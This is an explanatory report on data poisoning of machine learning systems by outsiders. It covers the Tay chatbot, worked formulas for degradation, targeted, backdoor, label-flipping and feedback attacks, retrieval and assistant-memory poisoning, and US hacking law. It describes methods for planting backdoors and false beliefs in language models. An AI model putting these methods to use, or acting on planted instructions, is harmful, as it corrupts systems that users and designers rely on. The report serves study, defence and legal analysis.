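# Data poisoning of machine learning systems by third parties: how it is done, who has a duty to prevent it, and whether designers can foresee it

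## What data poisoning is, and the question of blame raised by the chatbot Tay

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine learning system learns from. A poisoner adds, alters or mislabels examples in that data so that the system behaves as the poisoner wants or works worse. This report considers poisoning by outsiders, meaning people who neither design nor operate the system and do not work for those who do. Outsiders include someone typing into a chatbot and the owner of a website whose pages end up in a company's training data.

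People disagree about whether outsiders have a legal duty not to poison learning systems, or only an ethical one. They also disagree about whether it is reasonable to expect a designer, the person or company that builds a system and decides what it learns from, to anticipate poisoners when judging whether the system is safe. Both disputes became widely known in March 2016, when Twitter users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist abuse in less than a day.

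### How a system gets its behaviour from data

A machine learning system derives its behaviour from examples, through a training procedure that a programmer wrote, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that the programmer wrote directly. To build a spam filter, for example, the designer collects many thousands of emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam", and runs them through a model. The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers to give each email a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be spam. The training procedure measures the error between the score and the label, then works backwards through the model and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the scores mostly match the labels, and the designer uses the filter on unlabelled emails.

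A spam filter learns from labeled emails, without being given a definition of spam. *Liability With Regard to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 post on the site of Fordham IPLJ, a student law journal, notes that programmers control how such a system learns but not exactly what it learns. The training procedure also treats every example alike, regardless of who supplied it or why. If enough of the emails carry false labels, the same procedure that would have produced a good filter produces a bad one without malfunctioning.

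The large language models behind today's chatbots learn by the same method from different examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical sequence. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of internet writing. It then trains on a smaller set of good answers written by people. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, and the designer trains a second model to predict which they would prefer and uses its predictions to train the chatbot. Some systems, including Tay, continue to learn after release from whatever their users send them, which is called online learning.

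### Where outsiders can reach the data

Scraped web pages offer the broadest opportunity for poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model with 520 billion adjustable numbers would need about 11 trillion fragments of text, so developers gather text from many public sources, and anyone who can publish a page can add text that a scraper may collect. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and someone else can take control of the content at an address after the list is published.

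Attackers can also poison a system through user feedback, which includes ratings, corrections, spam reports, and sometimes the conversation itself. According to Vassilev and colleagues, around the time of Tay, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let later malicious mail through.

Outsiders can also supply labels, as when a designer asks volunteers or users to say what a photograph shows or which of two answers is better. A poisoner among them can corrupt the labels without changing the data itself. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, covers changes to both data and labels. Bad data counts as poisoning only if someone corrupted it deliberately. In 2015 Google Photos, which learned partly from users how to label pictures, labelled photographs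 of black people as gorillas. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) cites that episode alongside Tay as an embarrassment for its developers, but does not describe an attack.

It is less clear whether corrupting retrieved documents counts as data poisoning. Many chatbots look up documents when a user asks a question and compose the answer from what they find. An outsider who controls one of those documents can influence the answer without changing the trained model. An assistant's stored memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations, can be corrupted in a similar way. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers getting instructions or preferences written into that memory, which persistently changes the assistant's behaviour without retraining. Usage varies. Vassilev and colleagues class the manipulation of retrieved documents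 as a form of prompt injection and keep "data poisoning" for training data. Manipulating retrieved documents and poisoning training data raise similar questions of blame, because in both an outsider corrupts data that the designer chose to rely on.

Poisoning differs from tricking a finished model with a misleading input. Researchers have altered images of stop signs so that a vision system classifies them as speed limit signs. The trick works on the altered sign, and the system still recognises the next, unaltered one. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and place it at the deployment stage, after training has ended. Poisoning happens during training and stays in the model, so it can affect people who never had any contact with the poisoner. (A backdoor, learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, needs both a poisoned training set and a special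 input later.)

Data poisoning by a third party also differs from insider sabotage, although the resulting fault may be identical. If an engineer corrupts the company's training set, the company hired that engineer, gave them access to the data and could have supervised them. It has no such control over a stranger on the internet. Someone who breaks into the company's servers to alter the data is still an outsider, but has committed hacking as well as poisoning.

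### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016. It ran mainly on Twitter, with versions for the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, and wrote like a flippant 19-year-old. Its profile described it as having "zero chill". Microsoft called it an experiment in "conversational understanding" and told people that the more they chatted with it, the smarter it would get. The company had built it from anonymised public data and material from comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, and its website described the public data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered".

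After the launch, Tay kept learning, now from material that Microsoft had not cleaned. It analysed the tweets that people sent to it and worked their language into its own, as Scherer (2016) explains in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*. On launch day, one of its developers told BuzzFeed that more talk would make Tay's replies "more appropriate and more relevant" (quoted in Walker (2016), *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*), but that could only be true if what people said to Tay was appropriate and relevant.

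Pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan according to Fortune (2016), began sending Tay racist, misogynist and antisemitic messages. They also found that it would repeat anything they typed if told to. Within hours it was denying the Holocaust, endorsing genocide and insulting real people by name. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets, blocked some of the users behind them and took Tay offline shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after its release. By then it had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets. A week later Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test and soon had to withdraw it again.

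Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world example of poisoning, but the public record suggests it was probably poisoning mixed with a good deal of mimicry, in proportions that only Microsoft could have established. James Vincent of The Verge searched through the tweets and found, in a report carried by Zeus News (2016), that many of the nastiest were copies made on request, which required no learning. Other remarks came without such a request. In the middle of an unremarkable exchange, somebody asked Tay whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and it replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes how its writer's mild complaint about Tay's abilities drew an offensive reply about a pop singer. Such remarks are consistent with Tay having learned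 from abusive messages, though some could also have come from the material it had before launch. PCWorld reported that many people believed the repeated phrases went into Tay's vocabulary as well, but Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked.

In its first statement, which Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* printed in full, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. Walker doubted that the effort was coordinated, since people need no plan to send a chatbot rude messages for fun. Whether he was right matters for blame, because a secret plan by a few determined people is harder to foresee than the ordinary conduct of a crowd.

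On 25 March, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, published a fuller account and apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had put in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Some of this was visible from outside, since Tay gave safe, canned answers on certain sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", though he did not say what the oversight was. The company took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time" and would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent.

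Microsoft had some grounds for confidence, because it already ran a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, apparently without a major incident. Few commentators were persuaded. "I can't believe they didn't see this coming," said the computer scientist Kris Hammond in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016). MIT Technology Review reported an expert's view that Tay should have had word filters from the start to keep it from engaging with terms such as "Holocaust".

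### Who is to blame, and in what sense

In a post of 27 March for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, the lawyer Matthew Scherer asked whether the fault lay with the people who taught Tay to behave badly or with the people who designed it. He thought the answer hardly mattered legally in Tay's case, because he doubted that anyone it insulted would sue over the tweets of a make-believe teenager. But he expected that, as learning systems took on more important jobs, the law would give their developers some duty to guard against corruption.

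Scherer complained that the press had focused overwhelmingly on the users and too little on the designers. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that many stories ignored the group of people who had deliberately polluted the bot and treated its output as typical of online conversation. Both may be right about different articles. Miller and colleagues spread responsibility across the developers, the people who train the software and even the software itself. Deciding a lawsuit is harder than dividing moral responsibility, because a court has to decide who pays. It does so using a handful of ideas that an invented case can illustrate.

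Suppose a company sells a symptom checker that adjusts its advice based on users' ratings. Over several months, an attacker rates dangerous advice as helpful. The advice gets worse, and a patient who follows it ends up in hospital.

A legal duty is one that a court will enforce, while an ethical duty binds people whether or not a court would enforce it. The poisoner has plainly wronged the patient, but whether giving false ratings is also illegal depends on local law.

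Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would. To win a negligence claim against the company, the patient would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty (for example, by never checking the ratings for odd patterns), and that the breach caused her injury.

Product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product. Here the argument is about the condition of the symptom checker more than the conduct of its makers, and in some legal systems the patient need not prove carelessness. But it is uncertain whether software counts as a product. According to Fordham IPLJ in 2020, some American courts had treated software as a product and others as a service, and there had been very little litigation about systems that learn.

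A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. Courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether the company owed the patient a duty, whether its precautions were good enough, and how to treat the poisoner's role. Lawyers call the poisoner's false ratings an intervening act, meaning another person's conduct that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Such an act may end the defendant's liability, but is less likely to if the defendant should have expected it.

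Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the attack depends on how broadly the attack is described. It was easy to predict that somebody would try to corrupt a chatbot that learns from Twitter, but the exact method may not have been. Lee described the attack narrowly in the apology, saying that Microsoft had expected abuse but not this kind. Miller and colleagues describe it broadly. They argue that software that learns from the public always has this sort of weakness, so even developers who missed the particular risk should have expected Tay to behave in ways they had not predicted.

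There are five views on these questions, some of them compatible. Three concern the outsiders who poison the data. The first is that poisoning is already unlawful under statutes and doctrines that were not written with machine learning in mind. The second is that much of it breaks no law. The third is that some poisoning is ethically justified as protest or self-defence, whatever its legal status. The other two views concern designers. One is that anyone who builds a system to learn from strangers must anticipate hostile ones. The other is that designers cannot be responsible for everything outsiders might do.

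## How poisoned data changes what a system learns

Training is a search for the parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, that best fit the examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the parameters without touching the model. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, give it in this form:

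$$\max_{D_p} \; W(D', \theta_p^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_p^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

The part after "subject to" is the problem the designer solves. $D_{tr}$ is the honest training data and $D_p$ is the poisoned data. The $\cup$ joins them into one set, because the designer trains on both without knowing which is which. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is its average error on the data it trains on (many models add a small penalty for extreme parameter values). $\arg\min_\theta$ means "the values of $\theta$ that make this as small as possible", and $\in$ allows for several equally good answers. Training therefore produces parameters $\theta_p^*$ that fit the honest and poisoned examples together.

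The part before "subject to" is the poisoner's problem, which is to find the $D_p$ that makes $W$ as large as possible. $W$ is a score for how well the finished model serves the poisoner's purpose, calculated on $D'$, a separate set of unpoisoned examples. Finding $D_p$ is hard because it affects $W$ only through training, so the poisoner has to predict what the designer's training procedure will do with each possible set of false examples.

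An invented dose adviser is simple enough to work through by hand. It recommends a single dose of a drug to everyone and learns from patients' reports of the dose that suited them. Its only parameter, $\theta$, is the recommended dose in milligrams. The designer trains it by minimising the average squared difference between $\theta$ and the reports, and the number that does this is always the mean. With 100 honest reports averaging 10 mg, it recommends 10 mg. An outsider then sends in five false reports of 100 mg each:

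$$\theta_p^{*} = \frac{100 \times 10 + 5 \times 100}{105} = \frac{1500}{105} \approx 14.3 \text{ mg}$$

The recommendation rises by 43%, although the false reports make up less than 5% of the data.

If $p$ false reports of $v$ mg are added to $n$ honest ones with a mean of $m$, the recommended dose changes by $\frac{p}{n+p}(v-m)$, which is the poisoner's share of the data multiplied by the difference between the false value and the honest mean. If the adviser rejects reports above 100 mg, a poisoner who wants the highest dose does best by reporting 100 mg every time. But among 10,000 honest reports, the same five false reports would change the dose by less than 0.05 mg.

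Most models have no such simple solution, so the poisoner has to search for effective false examples. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to do this for a type of classifier that separates two groups of examples by the boundary with the widest margin. Because a slight change to one training example shifts that boundary by a predictable amount, they could calculate which small change to a false example would raise the error most, make the change, retrain and repeat. They tested the method on classifiers that learned from 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they present, adding one example, which has a large influence in such a small training set, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

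Deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind today's image and language systems, are harder to poison in this way. According to *Witches' Brew* (2020), the direct calculation is infeasible for them because it would require tracing each false example's effect through the entire training run. Attacks on these networks use shortcuts instead.

### General degradation

$W$ depends on the poisoner's goal. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, separates poisoners who want a system to work worse for everybody from those who want particular mistakes. For the first kind, $W$ is the model's error on ordinary inputs.

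Jagielski and colleagues studied data poisoning with real medical records. Doctors have to fit the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to the patient, and a slightly wrong dose can be dangerous. The researchers drew 1,400 records from a public dataset of 5,700 patients and trained linear models to predict each patient's weekly dose from demographic details, genetic variants and other medicines. They then added poisoned records and compared the predicted doses with the original ones.

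When poison made up 20% of the training data, the warfarin doses recommended by one widely used model changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. At 8% poison, the change was still about 75% or more for half of the patients. No patient took any of these doses. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested the same task with only 2% poison and again found that fewer patients had an acceptable recommended dose.

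The main version of the attack required the poisoner to know the training data and the learning method. But when Jagielski and colleagues calculated the poisoned warfarin records from a substitute dataset, the attack did at least as much damage.

Cinà and colleagues call it an open question whether outsiders can degrade a deep network's overall performance by poisoning its data, because the attacks that succeeded in experiments often required control of a large part of the training set. This kind of poisoning is also the easiest to notice, since the system does badly on the designer's own tests.

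### Errors on one target

A poisoner who wants one particular mistake has to keep the model accurate on everything else, or somebody will investigate. In the notation used above, the version that Cinà and colleagues give for this goal is

$$\min_{D_p} \; L(V, \theta_p^{*}) + L(V_t, \theta_p^{*})$$

where $V$ is a set of ordinary examples with their correct answers, and $V_t$ holds the targets, paired with the wrong answers that the poisoner wants. The poisoner now minimises, because both terms measure how far the model is from doing what the poisoner wants. The designer's half of the problem stays the same.

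Changing a system's output for a small group can take less poisoned data than changing it for everyone. Suppose the dose adviser calculates a separate average for patients over 80, and ten of the honest reports come from this group, also with a mean of 10 mg. If all five false reports claim to come from people over 80, the group's dose rises to 40 mg, while everyone else's stays at 10 mg. The designer could test the adviser on a hundred younger patients and find nothing wrong.

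With images, the crudest method is to put the target itself into the training data under the wrong label, but anyone who checks the labels will see the mistake. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to use poisoned images whose labels are correct. It depends on how a deep network sorts pictures. The network first converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer then draws a boundary between the classes according to those features. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have almost the same features. The poisoned image $p$ is the solution to

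$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $t$ is the target, say a certain picture of a fish, and $b$ is an ordinary picture of a dog. The first term brings the poisoned image's features close to those of the fish, and the second keeps it looking like the dog. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A person who labels the result will call it a dog, and will be right. In training, the last layer has to move its boundary so that the image falls on the dog side, and the fish, which has nearly the same features, ends up on that side too.

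Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They did this 1,099 times, each time adding a single poisoned image meant to make the model misclassify a different target image. The model got the target wrong every time, while its overall accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by only 0.2% on average.

The attack was easier because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. When the researchers retrained every layer of a smaller network, the way it calculated features also changed, and the poisoned image's features again resembled those of ordinary images. Attacks using about 50 poisoned images then had success rates of up to 60%. The poisoner also has to know how the model calculates its features, and Cinà and colleagues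 judge the method impractical without that knowledge.

Attackers also use correctly labelled examples for other purposes. Nightshade, a tool for artists who object to their pictures being used as training data, slightly alters images that still match their descriptions. Poisoners can also use such examples to degrade a system's overall performance, but the methods in Cinà and colleagues' survey alter a large share of the training set.

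### Backdoors

A backdoor lets the poisoner cause the error at will by adding a chosen signal, called the trigger, to an input. In the training data, every example with the trigger is paired with the answer the poisoner wants, so the model learns to connect the two. The formula is the same as for targeted errors, except that $V_t$ now holds inputs that contain the trigger.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with a detector for American traffic signs. They took a dataset of 8,612 images and added copies in which a stop sign had a small sticker on it and was labelled "speed limit". The trained detector misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. On ordinary signs, its average accuracy was between 87% and 90%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned detector. A customer who tested it only on ordinary images would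 have had little reason to reject it.

The researchers also put a sticker on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. In one version of the network, they found groups of artificial neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained that version on clean data to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 75% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 62% of those with the trigger.

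The attacker in *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, is a company that a customer pays to train a network, or one that supplies a ready-made network for the customer to adapt. Such a company can choose the training settings as well as the data. But the attack consisted of adding examples to the training set, which does not require a contract with the customer. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, cite other work from 2017 in which attackers with no access to the model used a small number of poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a face recognition system.

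Another variation on the dose adviser suggests why a small number of poisoned examples may be enough. Suppose the report form includes a box that no honest patient ever ticks, and the adviser averages the ticked reports separately. Five false reports with the box ticked will set that average at 100 mg, whether there are 100 honest reports or a million. A rare trigger is like that box because almost no honest data contains it. This probably helps explain why, in a 2025 experiment, about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

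Language models have also widened the range of possible triggers and effects. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes early attacks in which the trigger was a particular word or string of characters, and later ones in which it was the grammatical structure of a sentence. The planted behaviour can be a wrong classification or any property of the text the model writes, such as an insult or a political slant. Some attacks need no trigger. The poisoner changes the answers attached to training texts on a chosen subject, and the model misbehaves whenever an ordinary user raises that subject. This matters for blame because such an attack goes on harming users after the poisoner has left, whereas a backdoor does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger.

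### Wrong labels and false feedback

A poisoner who cannot alter the examples may still be able to alter their labels. In a task with two labels, coded 0 and 1, flipping a label means replacing $y$ with $1-y$. Training then pulls the model towards the wrong answer for that example and for others like it. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave deep networks completely random labels. The networks learned to reproduce every label in the training data but failed on new examples.

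Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of spam filters in which relabelling a small fraction of the spam as legitimate mail markedly reduced the share of spam the filter caught. In Biggio and colleagues' digit experiment, the false example began as an ordinary picture with its label flipped, and it did far more damage after they had adjusted the picture too. Outside the laboratory, Cinà and colleagues report, extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels with the tag "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Strangers can mislabel a search engine's data in this way if it relies on uploaders' descriptions of their pictures.

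User feedback gives an outsider less control than that. The user chooses a prompt and votes on the answer, but the model generates it. When the designer later trains on the votes, upvoted answers become more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Many people assumed that this could change a model's tone but not its factual knowledge, and that thousands of honest votes would outweigh a few dishonest ones.

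Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested both assumptions by simulating a single hostile user who tried to teach a language model that an invented animal exists. The user's prompts led the model to make this false claim about half the time, and the user voted for it whenever it appeared. If the model never made the claim, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, the reward would change very little. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 200 poisoned records mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. When the model had to choose between two statements about the animal, it picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards.

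The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With the same amount of poison it went back to its original answers, and even 5,000 poisoned records in a set of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce and appeared in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than overwriting facts it has learned. They call a different training method comparably vulnerable, but their figures for it were far lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They did not test commercial systems, which may have safeguards they could not examine.

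Their result on dilution is more troubling. In a multiple-choice test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without any poison. A hundred poisoned records among 10,000 ordinary ones raised that to 73%. At the same ratio, false reports of 100 mg would raise the dose adviser's recommendation by less than 1 mg. This is probably because every honest report to the dose adviser concerns the same number, whereas most honest feedback to a language model has nothing to do with the poisoned subject and so does little to counteract a hundred votes that all push the model in one direction.

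### Retrieved documents and stored memory

All the attacks described so far change the model's parameters $\theta$, but corrupting a retrieved document changes only the model's input. If $q$ is the user's question and $c$ is the set of documents the system retrieves, the answer is $f_\theta(q, c)$, and the outsider has written part of $c$. The effect ends when the operator removes the document, whereas poisoned parameters last until the designer retrains or repairs the model.

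A planted text must match the question closely enough for the search to select it, and then lead the model to the false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports an experiment that planted five such texts per question in a database of millions and obtained the chosen answer 90% of the time. The size of the database gave little protection, because the model reads only the few documents the search ranks highest. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds that the attack works only if the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the documents the search returns. A question with plenty of good, closely matching answers should therefore be harder to poison than an obscure one.

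*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on the notes that assistants keep between conversations, describes in two steps how such a memory works:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t) \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Some AI assistants keep notes between sessions. After each session, the system updates these notes from a record of what happened. When the user makes a new request, the system looks up the relevant notes and adds them to the request before the model begins to reason. If the assistant reads a hostile web page during one session, the page becomes part of that session's record, and a false statement from it can enter the notes and affect any later session. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker does nothing beyond planting text in something the assistant reads.

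*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested such attacks on commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outside text caused the models to store invented facts about the user, which an assistant could use in later conversations, after the original page was gone. The user sees advice that seems to be based on their own preferences.

Some of the earlier results on memory deserve more caution. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the inventors of one attack that used only ordinary queries claimed to get false records into memory more than 95% of the time, but tested it largely under idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that such attacks assume access to the memory store or to the victim's own assistant, which would require the victim's login. It considers the more realistic danger to be hostile web pages and other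 material that an assistant takes in through its tools.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds vulnerabilities in the model, in the prompts and in the surrounding system, so a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model may have designed the vulnerable part itself.

### What an outsider can do without breaking in

An outsider can carry out any of these attacks without breaking into anything if the system takes its data from a source the outsider can lawfully access. For each form of attack, the table gives a typical route open to outsiders and a version that would require a break-in or an insider's access.

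| Form | Route open to an outsider | Version that needs a break-in or an inside position |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Sending false examples to a system that learns from contributors | Changing records that the designer already holds |
| Errors on one target | Sending in false examples about one group or subject | Adding the same examples to a private dataset |
| Backdoors | Publishing examples that contain the trigger, then using the system normally | Controlling the training procedure, as in *BadNets* |
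| Wrong labels | Mislabelling one's own uploads, or labelling as a volunteer | Changing labels that the designer's staff have assigned |
| Altered examples with correct labels | Publishing one's own altered pictures | Replacing pictures in the designer's files |
| False feedback | Entering prompts and voting on the answers | Writing the model's answers in the feedback log |
| Retrieved documents | Publishing a page that the system may find | Planting a text in a company's internal files |
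| Stored memory | Planting text in a page or message that the assistant reads | Editing the memory store, or logging in as the user |

Attackers can more often add new data to a training set than change data that somebody else holds. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2012 that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but can often supply new data, for instance to websites that collect samples of malicious software. Jagielski and colleagues give a similar example from computer security, where companies update their threat detectors with reports from online platforms to which attackers can also submit reports. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a poisoner can leave altered pictures on the web until a scraper collects them.

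An outsider will usually know less than the attackers in these experiments, who often had the training data, the model or both. Knowing less tends to weaken an attack, but a poisoner can still prepare one without stealing the data or model. Many designers start from public models that anyone can study, and a poisoner can often practise on a substitute model or dataset.

The amount of harm depends very little on whether the poisoner broke in. The five false reports of 100 mg raised the dose adviser's recommendation to 14.3 mg, and the outsider could have sent them through the same form that honest patients use. If the outsider had instead broken into the database and changed five stored reports from 10 mg to 100 mg, the recommendation would have been 14.5 mg.

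## The case that outsiders already have a legal duty not to poison

Many laws against hacking punish damage as well as break-ins, so they may cover poisoning even though an outsider can often do it without breaking into anything. The strongest argument that outsiders already have a legal duty not to poison relies on one provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking.

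### Causing damage without breaking in

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied these words to several kinds of attack on learning systems. They imagined an attacker who is a legitimate user of a paid image recognition service and has no direct access to its training data. The attacker can only send queries and feedback, some of which the company later uses for retraining.

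They concluded that poisoning such a system is a prima facie violation, meaning the elements of the offence appear present and the defendant would need to answer them. The symptom checker described earlier, which an attacker corrupts by rating dangerous advice as helpful, fits their assumptions well enough to test each element.

The attacker certainly transmits something. Siva Kumar and colleagues call a poisoner's inputs "code" or "commands", but "information" seems to fit a rating better. Courts have accepted transmission over the internet or on a physical medium such as a USB stick. A scraped web page is a harder case, because the designer's scraper fetches it. But the offence is causing a transmission, and someone who publishes a page so that scrapers will collect it has arguably done that.

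A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. Courts have read this to cover practically every computer with an internet connection, so the company's servers qualify.

Congress defined "damage" to include "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data and programs. The symptom checker is still available after the attack, so the argument must be about integrity. Siva Kumar and colleagues think corrupting a model very likely impairs its integrity. The dose adviser shows why this is plausible, since five false reports were enough to change the only number in its model.

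The attacker must also intend to cause the damage, not just to send the ratings. This requirement excludes a patient who clicks the wrong button but covers a poisoner, who by definition corrupts the data on purpose.

The remaining element is "without authorization". In section 1030(a)(5)(A) these words describe the damage, whereas in the next two offences they describe access to the computer. A prosecutor could therefore concede that the company allowed the attacker to use the rating form by inviting users to rate the advice, and still argue that nobody had given permission to ruin the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues do not examine how this element applies to poisoning, and their conclusion is most open to criticism here.

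An older case, *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), gives the prosecutor some support. A union organised a flood of phone calls and emails to a housebuilding company. The federal appeals court allowed the company's claim for intentional damage to go ahead, but rejected its separate claim of unauthorised access because anyone was free to phone or email the company. So people can commit the damage offence through a channel open to the public. However, the calls and emails affected availability, while a poisoned model raises the less familiar question of integrity.

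### Why tricking a finished model is different

Siva Kumar and three colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about evasion, which means tricking a finished model. In one of their examples, researchers added noise to an X-ray so that a system classified an abnormal image as normal. Nobody had destroyed or corrupted the system's files or made its data less usable, so there was probably no damage in the statutory sense. The four later presented their work at the Black Hat security conference. According to SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning’s square peg*, the talk covered evasion, poisoning and two ways of copying a model or its data, and only poisoning would cause damage. One of the speakers, Kendra Albert of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, compared attacks on learning systems to the card game Go Fish, because they need no access to any closed part of a computer.

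The line is less firm than this suggests. In the same paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues also find a prima facie violation in "reprogramming", where an attacker uses special queries to make a model do a job its maker never intended, such as getting an image classifier to count squares. Like evasion, reprogramming leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Two of the four had also taken a broader view of evasion in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues, 2018), which considered an attacker who fools a bank's system into reading a cheque as worth more than it is. They thought prosecutors could argue that the altered image was code and the bank's lost money was damage.

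If courts took that broader view, poisoning would be an even clearer case. The 2018 paper says an attack like the warfarin experiment by Jagielski and colleagues would plausibly be a violation. It is more tentative about open-ended systems such as Tay. A dosing model's output can be compared with a correct dose, but it is hard to say when a chatbot that learns from conversation has been damaged, or which remark damaged it. By 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues treated Tay as the standard example of poisoning without returning to that difficulty.

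The same reasoning gives mixed results for the newer attacks. A planted web page that a chatbot retrieves does not change the model, so the case looks more like evasion. A false statement that ends up in an assistant's stored memory is easier to prosecute, because the memory is data on a computer and the statement makes it inaccurate.

### The access offence after *Van Buren*

Section 1030(a)(2) contains a separate offence for anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. Someone who rates advice through an ordinary account has permission to use the computer, so the only question is whether they exceeded that permission.

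When Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote, federal appeals courts disagreed about what counts as exceeding authorised access. Four held that people do so if they use their access for an improper purpose, which usually means breaking an agreement, a policy or terms of service. Three others required the user to get past a technical barrier. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning might be an offence under the first reading, because it arguably breaches the common term against interfering with or disrupting a service, but probably was not one under the second.

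The following year, the U.S. Supreme Court chose the narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as they had predicted. The defendant, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched for a licence plate in a police database in return for money, as part of an FBI sting. He had used his own valid login, and although the search broke his department's rules, he was entitled to see that kind of record. The Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three.

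The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down". A person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area of it such as a folder or database, and a bad motive does not make permitted access unauthorized. The majority also warned that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of people would be criminals for such things as sending a personal email from work.

A poisoner who uses only the feedback form now faces little risk of liability under section 1030(a)(2). The provision also requires the offender to obtain information, whereas poisoners mostly supply it. The law firm Steptoe's *To understand the CFAA* argues that the Court did not settle how an owner may limit access, and that carefully worded contract terms might still do so if they prohibit access to information and not just certain uses of it. Even if that is right, such terms would help more against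 someone who copies data than against someone who sends it.

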